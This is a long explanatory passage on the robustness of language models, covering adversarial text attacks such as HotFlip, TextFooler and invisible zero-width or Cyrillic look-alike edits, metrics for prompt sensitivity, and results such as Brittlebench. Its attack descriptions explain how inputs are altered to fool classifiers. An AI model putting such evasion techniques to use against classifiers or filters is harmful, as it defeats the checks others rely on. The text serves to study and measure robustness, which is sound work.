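Images have more variants than short texts do, so the number of possible texts doesn't explain the difficulty. If each pixel may move by up to two brightness levels, it has five permitted values, and even a 28-by-28 image has $5^{784}$ permitted versions. Searching them is still easy because each pixel moves so little that the gradient stays fairly accurate while all the pixels move together.

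HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters on average to fool a character-level news classifier. Changing one letter was sometimes enough. When "mood" became "mooP", the classifier labeled a "World" story "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character change only if it produced a string outside the vocabulary, which rules out turning "now" into "not". People classified the changed stories almost as accurately as the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7% and 87.5%.

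Changing a model's output by swapping whole words was harder. The researchers allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and an embedding similarity above 0.8, and they excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack that Morris and colleagues later tightened, does not need gradients. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for attackers who can only send inputs and receive the model's confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones the output depends on most. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 supposed synonyms, discards those that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original, and keeps the most useful one.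 It repeats this word by word until the output changes.

With 50 substitutes for each of its eleven words, the kettle review would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ versions. TextFooler tries at most 11 deletions and 550 substitutions, though it may miss a damaging combination. On long film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. On short reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when the program targeted the most influential words, but only to 68.3% when it picked words at random.

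HotFlip's 2% success rate and TextFooler's high rates can't be compared directly because they come from different models and data. TextFooler also allowed word similarities as low as 0.7 and had no limit on the number of words it could change. Morris and colleagues found that such loose limits greatly raise the success rate.

Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest because they targeted classifiers that are small by today's standards. But the basic division between text and images has lasted, and *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) still describes text attacks as operating over discrete tokens and image attacks as optimising pixels directly.

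### Can a change to text be invisible?

The contrast between invisible attacks on images and visible ones on text has exceptions on both sides. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, include text edits that a reader would not notice but that change the tokens the model receives, such as inserting zero-width characters or replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same.

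Conversely, many standard changes to images are easy to see, such as the fog and snow in ImageNet-C. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the full brightness range. They defended it by noting that the digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them. Text researchers make the same argument about typos.

Text has no equivalent of the size below which a change to an image is invisible, whatever the image shows. The hidden characters are a few special tricks, and among ordinary edits even a one-letter change may be too large to be invisible. Readers may also overlook a visible edit. The survey mentions that people often ignore the exact order of letters in a word, which is useful to an attacker but does not provide a general limit below which edits go unnoticed.

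### Do texts still have different vocabularies?

The survey's third difference concerns support, the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring under a distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that photographs and sketches mostly share a support because both consist of pixels with values from 0 to 255. They differ in density, or how likely each image is. Two languages may have few words in common, in which case their supports also differ.

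This was a practical problem for models with a fixed list of whole words. As Ebrahimi and colleagues describe, such a model replaces every word outside its list with one "unknown" token, so a misspelt "kettel" and a word in another language become the same input. Subword tokenisers mostly avoid this by splitting an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are on the list. Byte-level tokenisers can encode any string because computers store all text as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values, like an 8-bit pixel.

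If photographs and sketches share a support because they use the same pixel values, then English and Finnish reviews share one because they use the same bytes. The survey's argument is loose because it counts everything the image format can store, even though a collection of holiday photographs may have practically no chance of containing a pencil sketch. Supports now mostly coincide in both fields under the survey's definition, but can differ in both under a stricter one.

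A model can encode a string without handling it well. A rare spelling may break into pieces that seldom occurred together in training, which gives it a low density in the training distribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied a character-level model, which could also accept any string. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words closest to the model's internal representation included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". They suggested that such models are more likely to go wrong under small edits because every string gets its own representation. Without an "unknown" token to replace a misspelt word, a model may confuse it with another word. This evidence comes from selected examples in a small network, so it may not carry over to current language models.

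### Substitutes for pixel distance

Researchers have tried several measures to limit the size of a change to text, as $\epsilon$ does for images. Each allows some changes it should exclude, or excludes some it should allow.

| Measure | What it checks | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many characters or words differ | "now safe" and "not safe" differ by one letter |
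| Embedding similarity | How close the vectors of two words or sentences are | "good" and "bad" can have similar vectors |
| Fluency | Whether the text is grammatical, or probable according to a language model | "A girl is running" is as fluent as "A kid is running" but adds information |
| Entailment | Whether a second model judges that each text follows from the other | The judging model can itself be wrong after a harmless change |

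Jin and colleagues used the "kid" example to explain one of TextFooler's errors. If the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from "a kid with red hat is running", the swap changes the correct answer from "yes" to "can't tell". Their other examples include "One man testify the ransom money to the other" (originally "shows") and "A man with headphones is motorcycle" (originally "biking"). A good grammar checker should catch both, but it would also reject many harmless typos.

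In TextFooler's results, the average similarity between sentence embeddings depended almost entirely on the share of words changed, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that both measures are useful. It could equally mean that the embeddings added little to a word count, although they should do better because they are trained to reflect meaning.

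Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) give an example in *PerturbScore* that supports the less favourable reading. They changed five words in a news story about Apple recalling laptop batteries, first with TextFooler and then with random words, so the edit distance was the same by design. TextFooler turned "recall" into "reminds" and "Product" into "Commodities", while the random version turned "Apple" into "Overcast" and "said" into "rewarded". Sentence similarity was 0.889 for TextFooler's version and 0.880 for the random one. BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words, gave 0.951 and 0.947. Since random words scored almost as high, these measures do not capture much meaning. They also did not predict the effect on BERT, whose output changed only for TextFooler's version.

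Entailment comes closest to what testers want to know. A reliable judge of entailment would accept replacing "girl" with "kid" but reject the reverse, and it would also reject replacing "good" with "bad". However, the judge is usually another trained model, which can also be fooled by small edits. TextFooler reduced a BERT entailment model's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In one case, replacing "uniforms" with "garment" in "The boys are in band uniforms" changed the model's output. Some of TextFooler's edits alter the correct answer, so 4.0% understates the model's reliability, but a tester would still not want to depend on such a model alone.

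Li and colleagues tried to measure an edit by its effect on a classifier. For each edited text, they looked for the smallest radius in embedding space within which some change would shift the classifier's output as much as the edit did. They then trained a second network to predict this radius from the text and the edit. This puts edits and continuous changes on one scale, but the scale depends on the classifier. If the classifier's output barely depends on the word "happy", replacing it with "unhappy" counts as a tiny change, which would mislead a tester who wants to know whether the classifier should have changed its answer.

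Pixel distance is also an imperfect measure of how much an image has changed. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance although the picture looks the same. Weissl and colleagues note that a low distance does not guarantee that the scene's content is preserved. Their program tried to keep both the pixel distance and the distance between the prompts' embeddings low, but in 24% to 40% of assessments, depending on the model, people did not accept the result as clear enough to do the task.

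### Models that take both images and text

Some models accept an image and text together, so researchers can compare the two within one system. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) explains that images are generally easier to attack by optimising the input, because pixels are nearly continuous.

Studies disagree on whether multimodal models are more sensitive to ordinary image damage, such as blur, or to ordinary text damage, such as typos. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, found that 12 models were more sensitive to image changes. Weissl and colleagues tested four newer models on locating objects in pictures and found that changing only the image was never significantly the most damaging option. Changing the prompt was significantly worse for two of the models on some sets of images,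 and the other two showed no clear difference. The studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. The comparison also depends on how large a change to the image is treated as equal to a given change to the text, and Weissl and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on the two are not directly equivalent.

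## How is sensitivity to prompt wording measured?

Most measurements of prompt sensitivity start by running the model on every combination of a set of items and several prompts that ask for the same thing. The results form a grid, where $Y_{ij}=1$ if the model answers item $i$ correctly under prompt $j$, and $Y_{ij}=0$ if it does not. The metrics differ mainly in how they reduce this grid to a single number, and the choice matters a lot.

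Suppose two models classify four product reviews, all of them positive, under four wordings of the instruction, A to D.

| | Model 1 (A, B, C, D) | Model 2 (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Review 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Review 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Review 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accuracy | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 75%, 75%, 25%, 25% |

Both models have a mean accuracy of 50%, and each has one review out of four that it gets right under every prompt. But model 1 scores 50% with any prompt, because it always gets exactly one of reviews 2 and 3 right. Model 2 gets reviews 2 and 3 either both right or both wrong, so its score depends heavily on the prompt.

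### Comparing the accuracy of each prompt

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy under prompt $j$, the average of its column in the grid. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define the spread as

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j.$$

It is 0 for model 1 and 50 points for model 2. The tool FormatSpread generates its prompts from a hand-written grammar of formats. Given a template with the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", the grammar varies the capitalisation, the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of any options, but not the words. It also excludes layouts that people would be unlikely to write. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the prompts mean the same thing, but the result measures sensitivity only to formatting.

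The spread depends on just two prompts, so a single odd one can determine it. The standard deviation uses all $n$ of them:

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j (A_j - \bar{A})^2},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the mean accuracy. It is 0 for model 1 and 25 points for model 2. It always lies between $\text{spread}/\sqrt{2n}$ and half the spread, which is handy for checking published figures. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give a standard deviation of 0.005 and a range of 0.17 for the same 12 accuracies of one model. Twelve numbers with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.

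Scoring errors also affect both metrics. For example, a new template may lead the model to reply "(2)" when the scoring script counts only "B" as correct. For the same model and questions, Hua and colleagues got a standard deviation of 0.28 when they scored by the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second language model judged the written answers.

The standard deviation treats gains and losses alike, but a user may only care about losses. According to *Brittlebench*, Cao and colleagues (2024) argued that performance under the worst prompt is more informative than the average. "Worst prompt" can mean two things, though:

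$$\min_j A_j \;\geq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j Y_{ij}.$$

The left side is the accuracy of the worst single prompt, which is 50% for model 1 and 25% for model 2. The right side is the accuracy when each of the $N$ items gets the prompt that is worst for it, which is 25% for both models. HELM scores its perturbed items in this second, stricter way. A company that uses the same template for every review needs the left-hand number. The right-hand number is more relevant when each user writes their own prompt, although it assumes that every user writes the worst prompt for their item.

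### Performance drop rate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first called PromptBench, search for damaging prompts instead of sampling them. Earlier attacks looked for a separate change to each item. Here the program looks for one change $\delta$ to the instruction $P$ that raises the model's total loss $\mathcal{L}$ over a whole dataset:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big[f([P+\delta, x]), y\big].$$

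The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes, such as typos, synonyms or an irrelevant sentence at the end. The performance drop rate (PDR) is then

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the changed prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}.$$

The score is accuracy for classification and a task-specific measure for translation or reading comprehension. Zhu and colleagues chose a relative measure because a five-point drop is not comparable across different scales. A fall from 90% to 81% and one from 50% to 45% both give a performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.1.

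But dividing by the original score does not correct for guessing. On a task with two equally common answers, a model that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all of its advantage over random guessing, but its PDR is only 0.17.

The measure is also lopsided. If model 2 goes from prompt A to prompt C, its PDR is $1 - 25/75 = 0.67$. In the other direction it is $1 - 75/25 = -2$. PDR can't exceed 1 for a drop but has no lower limit for a gain, so a few large gains can dominate an average. When Zhu and colleagues took prompts that had lowered T5-large's performance and tried them on Vicuna, the average PDR for one attack was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. This average doesn't show that the changed prompts usually helped Vicuna.

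The measured drop also depends on the starting prompt. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that performed best. Some of these probably did well partly by luck on the sampled items, in which case their scores would have fallen somewhat under any rewording. Comparing the attacked prompts with random rewordings of the same originals would show how much of the drop the search caused.

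### Do models keep their ranking?

Someone choosing between models may care less about the scores than about which model comes out ahead. To measure this, Hua and colleagues rank $K$ models under each prompt and compute Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of prompts:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. They then average over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the order never changes. In the example, model 2 leads under A and B and model 1 leads under C and D, so $\rho$ is 1 for two of the six pairs of prompts and −1 for the other four. The average is −0.33.

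The value of $\rho$ depends on which models are compared. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, $\rho$ falls to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven. Including models of very different ability also raises $\rho$, because a new prompt rarely reverses a large gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Hua and colleagues report an average $\rho$ of 0.50 for four open models and 0.90 once they add three commercial ones, with the same judge scoring the answers.

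Rank correlation also counts a swap between models 0.1 points apart the same as a swap between models 10 points apart. Sclar and colleagues avoid this by setting a margin $d$. Among cases where one model beats another by at least $d$ under one format, they count how often the other model wins by at least $d$ under a different format. For two sizes of Llama 2 and a margin of two points, this happened 14% of the time. They also test whether each of the two opposite results is statistically significant, to avoid counting noise as a reversal.

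### Measuring changes within each item

Model 1 has a spread of zero, yet its answers to half of the reviews depend on the prompt. To capture this, a metric has to look along the rows of the grid. *Brittlebench* does so by splitting the variance of the grid's entries into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

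$V_{\text{item}}$ is large if some items are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is large if the model answers the same item correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the share of the variance in $Y$ that comes from changing the prompt.

For model 1, the four reviews have average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of these averages is 0.125. The variances within the reviews are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which also average 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125/0.25, or 0.5. Model 2 has the same review averages and within-review variances, so it also scores 0.5.

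$V_{\text{prompt}}$ has two parts. The first is the squared standard deviation of the prompt accuracies, $s^2$, which measures how much better some prompts are overall. The second comes from items that react differently to the same prompts. For model 1, the first part is zero and the second is 0.125. For model 2, each part is 0.0625. The brittleness score can therefore be high when the spread is zero, so reporting only the brittleness score doesn't show whether a better prompt exists.

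Because the score is a share of variance, it can also be high for a very accurate model. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 items right under all four prompts and gets the last one right under two of them. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but prompt changes on that one item account for about half of its small total variance, so its brittleness score is also about 0.5. To combine several benchmarks, *Brittlebench* adds up the prompt variances and the total variances before dividing, so benchmarks with very little variance have little influence on the combined score.

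The brittleness score is closely related to Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement that AdvGLUE used for its human labellers. One can treat each prompt as a labeller who marks items right or wrong. For a single benchmark with $n$ prompts,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\times\text{brittleness score}.$$

Hua and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 across 12 templates for one model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, after people checked the answers. That corresponds to a brittleness score of about 0.22. They also report perfect agreement, the share of items with the same result under every template, including items the model always gets wrong. Perfect agreement is 50% for both models in the example.

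ProSA, a 2024 study by Zhuo and colleagues, introduced another measure at the level of items, the PromptSensiScore. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, describes it as measuring how much a model's responses to the same item vary across equivalent prompts. The simplest score of this kind takes the difference in score between every two prompts on an item and averages over pairs and items:

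$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k} |Y_{ij} - Y_{ik}|.$$

For reviews 2 and 3, four of the six pairs of prompts disagree, so both models have an average score of 0.33. Unlike the brittleness score, this average is not a share of the total variance, so the model with 99.5% accuracy would score below 0.01. Neither score shows whether one prompt is better than another.

### Measuring changes without an answer key

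All of these metrics require the correct answers, and they treat all wrong answers as the same. If the correct option is A and a model replies B, C, D and B under four prompts, its row in the grid is 0, 0, 0, 0, so the model looks perfectly stable.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure the answers themselves. For an item $x$, let $\bar{p}(c)$ be the probability that the model outputs class $c$, averaged over the prompts. With $C$ possible classes, the sensitivity is the normalised entropy

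$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c}\bar{p}(c)\ln\bar{p}(c).$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives every answer equally often. The model that replied B, C, D and B scores 0.75. In the review example, sensitivity is 1 for reviews 2 and 3 and 0 for the others, so both models average 0.5.

Entropy does not separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own uncertainty. If a model gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 50% each under every prompt, the wording has no effect, but $S(x)$ is 1. Errica and colleagues treat output uncertainty as a separate matter, and in their experiments it largely is, because they made the models nearly deterministic, so that each prompt contributed a single answer. If the formula is applied to the probabilities instead, the average entropy within each prompt has to be subtracted to isolate the effect of wording.

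Their other metric, consistency, compares two items $x$ and $x'$ that have the same correct class:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |\bar{p}(c \mid x) - \bar{p}(c \mid x')|,$$

averaged over all such pairs. It needs the correct labels, because the tester has to know which items belong together. Errica and colleagues suggest that if a sensitive model is also consistent, the same rewordings probably cause similar mistakes across the class, and the developer should work on the prompt. If it is inconsistent, the model itself may be the problem.

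Model 1 is a counterexample. It labels review 2 "positive" under half of the prompts and review 3 "positive" under the other half. The two reviews have the same average prediction, so the consistency of this pair is 1, but every prompt that gets one review right gets the other wrong. Both models have an overall consistency of 0.625, although only model 2 would benefit from a better prompt. Averaging over prompts before comparing reviews discards the information about which prompt caused which mistake.

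#### Changes in probability

A model can also become less confident without changing its answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, wanted an index that rises when a model gives more different responses, gives them in more even proportions, gives responses that differ in meaning, or varies in its confidence in the same response. They take $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the same intent, record the model's response $y_j$ to each, and compute how likely the model would have been to give that response under every other prompt:

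$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_{y_j}}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)}\right|.$$

Here $L_{y_j}$ is the length of the response in tokens, and dividing by it makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all sets of prompts.

Suppose a model outputs "positive" under two prompts, with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. Both terms are $\log(0.9/0.6)$, so $\psi$ is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. If the model instead outputs "negative" under the second prompt, with probability 0.6 there and 0.1 under the first, the terms are $\log(0.9/0.4)$ and $\log(0.6/0.1)$, and $\psi$ rises to 1.30.

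POSIX also works for open-ended text such as essays. But the tester needs access to the probability of a given text under a given prompt, which some commercial services do not provide. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two responses with the same meaning but different words can have very different probabilities, so harmless variation in style raises the index. Because the index divides by length, it understates sensitivity when a long explanation stays the same and only the final number changes, since the one token that matters is a small part of the average. POSIX has no upper limit, and a value of 0.41 means little except in comparison with values for other models or prompts.

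Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for changes that may not reach the output at all. They mask the words of a multiple-choice question in every possible combination and record $v$, the log-odds of the correct answer. The interaction of a set of words $S$ is the contribution that appears only when all of them are present:

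$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'}).$$

For "green hand", an expression for a beginner, this is $v$ with both words, minus $v$ with each word alone, plus $v$ with neither. After rescaling the interactions, the metric, IPS, takes those that are large under at least one of two templates, $T$ and $\hat{T}$, and averages

$$\frac{|I_S(T) - I_S(\hat{T})|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|I_S(T)| + |I_S(\hat{T})|\big)}.$$

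In one example from Qin and colleagues, an interaction goes from 0.6242 to 0.6076 and contributes about 0.03. Another goes from 0.5175 to −0.0594 and contributes 2. Any change of sign contributes exactly 2, the maximum, even if the new value is barely below zero. The method also requires $2^n$ masked versions of an $n$-word question under each template, or 4,096 for 12 words. Qin and colleagues found that most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. This may help explain sensitivity, but an unstable interaction does no harm to a user who gets the same answer either way.

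### How many prompts are enough?

A few prompts are enough to estimate mean accuracy, but the maximum tends to rise and the minimum to fall as more prompts are tested. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread between maximum and minimum is about 9 points with 10 prompts, 11 with 20 and 15 with 100, even though the model is equally sensitive in all three cases. Perfect agreement and the share of items answered correctly under every prompt also depend on the number of prompts, since adding prompts can lower them but not raise them.

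Sclar and colleagues measured how the spread grows with the number of formats sampled, using 500 formats for each of 31 tasks. For about 17% of the tasks, they expected the spread to grow by at least 5 points when the sample doubled from 10 to 20 formats. They therefore describe their results with 10 formats as a lower bound. Spreads from papers that used different numbers of prompts are not comparable.

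Averages and standard deviations stabilize with fewer prompts. Hua and colleagues report that 12 templates gave nearly the same variation and rank correlation on ARC-Challenge as more than 100 did. Errica and colleagues used 30 rewordings because more made little difference to their metrics. Neither number is a general rule. Errica and colleagues had language models write the rewordings, and prompts written by people may vary more. A stable estimate from 30 such rewordings can therefore misstate how much results vary across the prompts people write.

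The measured spread between prompts also depends on the number of test items. Suppose every answer were an independent coin toss, so that no prompt was better than any other. With 100 items, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 5 points, and the best and worst of 10 prompts would differ by about 15 points. With 1,000 items, they would differ by about 5 points. Real answers are more stable than coin tosses, so the error is usually smaller, but a spread of a few points on a small test set may be just noise.

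#### Saving runs

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each takes 320,000 runs. FormatSpread reduces this number with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among several options. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. At every step, it draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that do badly early on are soon no longer tested. FormatSpread spends half its budget searching for the best format this way and the other half searching for the worst, reusing the earlier results.

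With 51,200 runs, the method found formats whose spread was within 1 point of the true value on average. Dividing the runs evenly among the formats gave an error of up to 4 points. For this comparison, Sclar and colleagues rescored the selected formats on all the data. This matters because a format chosen for its high score on a small batch probably scored that high partly by chance.

PromptEval, by Polo and colleagues (2024), estimates the whole distribution of accuracy across prompts on a limited budget. Estimates of this kind are possible because the cells of the grid are related. If prompt C has failed on several easy items, it will probably fail on harder ones too. A standard model from educational testing expresses this as

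$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of prompt $j$ and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. The tester runs a random sample of the cells, fits the two sets of numbers, and uses them to predict the missing cells. Averaging each column then gives an estimated accuracy for every prompt, from which one can read off the median or the 5th percentile.

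A model this simple assumes that a better prompt is better for every item. It could recover the four equal accuracies of model 1, but it could not predict that C and D help with review 3 and hurt with review 2. It is therefore better for estimating the distribution of scores than for identifying which items are unstable.

#### Prompt or chance?

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right whatever the wording. If the tester runs each of four prompts once, 14 of the 16 equally likely outcomes will include both right and wrong answers, and the item will look sensitive to the prompt.

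To separate the two effects, the variance needs a third part. With $R$ for the run, *Brittlebench* gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{j,R}[Y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(\mathbb{E}_R[Y])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y)\big].$$

The last term is the variation between runs of the same prompt on the same item, so estimating it requires more than one run. *Brittlebench* used one run per combination, so its $V_{\text{prompt}}$ includes any random variation, and it reports the figure as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. Running each prompt several times would fix this but take several times as much compute.

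Evaluators usually limit random variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. This removes most of the variation, though some remains in commercial systems. It can also magnify small effects. If a rewording lowers the probability of the correct answer from 51% to 49%, the output at temperature zero changes from always right to always wrong, while accuracy on that item under random sampling falls by only two percentage points.

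### Which metric for which purpose?

To compare models, a tester should run all of them on the same random sample of prompts and report the mean and standard deviation of each model's accuracy, and how often the models' ranking reverses by a meaningful margin. The PDR is less suitable if a search found different prompts for each model. The brittleness score is a poor basis for comparison when the models differ much in accuracy, because its denominator then differs between models too.

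The spread is the most useful figure for choosing a prompt because it shows how much there is to gain. Low sensitivity, as Errica and colleagues define it, can show that rewording will hardly change the answers, and it can be measured before anyone has labelled the data. High sensitivity does not mean that rewording will help, as with model 1. Sclar and colleagues consider it valid for someone building a system to choose a single format that works well enough. They also found that changing one feature of a format at a time did not steadily lead to better formats, so it makes sense to try a varied sample. The best one then needs to be tested on new items, because its score on the items used to select it will be too high.

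The lowest accuracy in a sample of prompts is not a guaranteed minimum, although it is often called a lower bound, because an untested prompt may do worse. If the prompts are a random sample of those that users write, the tester can still make a statistical claim. Suppose 59 prompts all score above 80%. If more than 5% of users' prompts did not score above 80%, the chance of missing all of them would be less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of users' prompts score above 80%, provided that each score is itself accurate. With 10 prompts, the tester could claim this with the same confidence for only 74% of users' prompts. To guarantee a minimum for every permitted prompt, the tester needs either to test them all, which is feasible for a small set of formats, or to have a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter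 the prediction.

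## How much do models change their answers when a prompt is reworded?

When a question is reworded without changing its meaning, recent models usually lose between zero and five points of accuracy on average. Typos and stray characters tend to lower accuracy more. Answers to individual questions also change far more often than the drop in average accuracy would suggest.

### The early results

The first measurements were more alarming. Sclar and colleagues varied only the capitalisation, separators and spacing of a prompt, and this changed accuracy by up to 76 points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) instead reworded the instructions, testing 20 models on 39 tasks with over 6.5 million test cases in all. The rewordings changed both the scores and the ranking of the models, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language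 Models* (2026).

According to the same review, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested models on the worst wording of each query and found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored as low as 9.4%, about 45 points below its score with the best wordings. A single user would rarely choose the worst wording for every query. Newer models still have the problem, however. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a program to write damaging paraphrases of factual questions, and found that stronger models made fewer errors on any one paraphrase but still often failed in the worst case.

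### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta revised in October 2026, covers more kinds of change. It tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six of its eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Only two of the open-weight models were tested on those two.

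The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words, merged or split words and extra spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. In the last group, GPT-4o paraphrased the question with new vocabulary, with new syntax or without restrictions.

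The paper calls a change semantics-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, so strictly it checked for label preservation. GPT-5 judged 2,400 items altered by the four riskiest changes and rejected five. In some of these, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" had changed the logic of the question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time. AdvGLUE's attacks, which were found by searching for damaging variants, failed this kind of check much more often.

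The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
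| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A typical change lowers scores by less than these figures. Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop came from inserting runs of up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which hardly anyone would type. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points, even though they affected about half of the words. The average loss across all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

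Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, and it raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by 2 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewriting them in more standard language.

GPT-5's results look odd. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Even putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1 from that change. On the clean prompts, its accuracy was 74.0%, lower than the 75.7% of the small Qwen3 4B. This may be partly because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The losses also varied a lot between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for the loss from paraphrasing runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

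GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed in a different set-up. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested it on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed output format. Accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.8% each time, whereas a persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4.0 points in *Brittlebench*. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is stable on harder material, because the LSAT questions were so easy for it that few of its answers can have been borderline.

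A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counts as a change, and the two 70B models started only 1.7 points apart. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

Some results were much worse than any in the table. Pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied the altered words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number". Such a program doesn't run, though the model may have understood the task.

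### How much of the variation comes from scoring?

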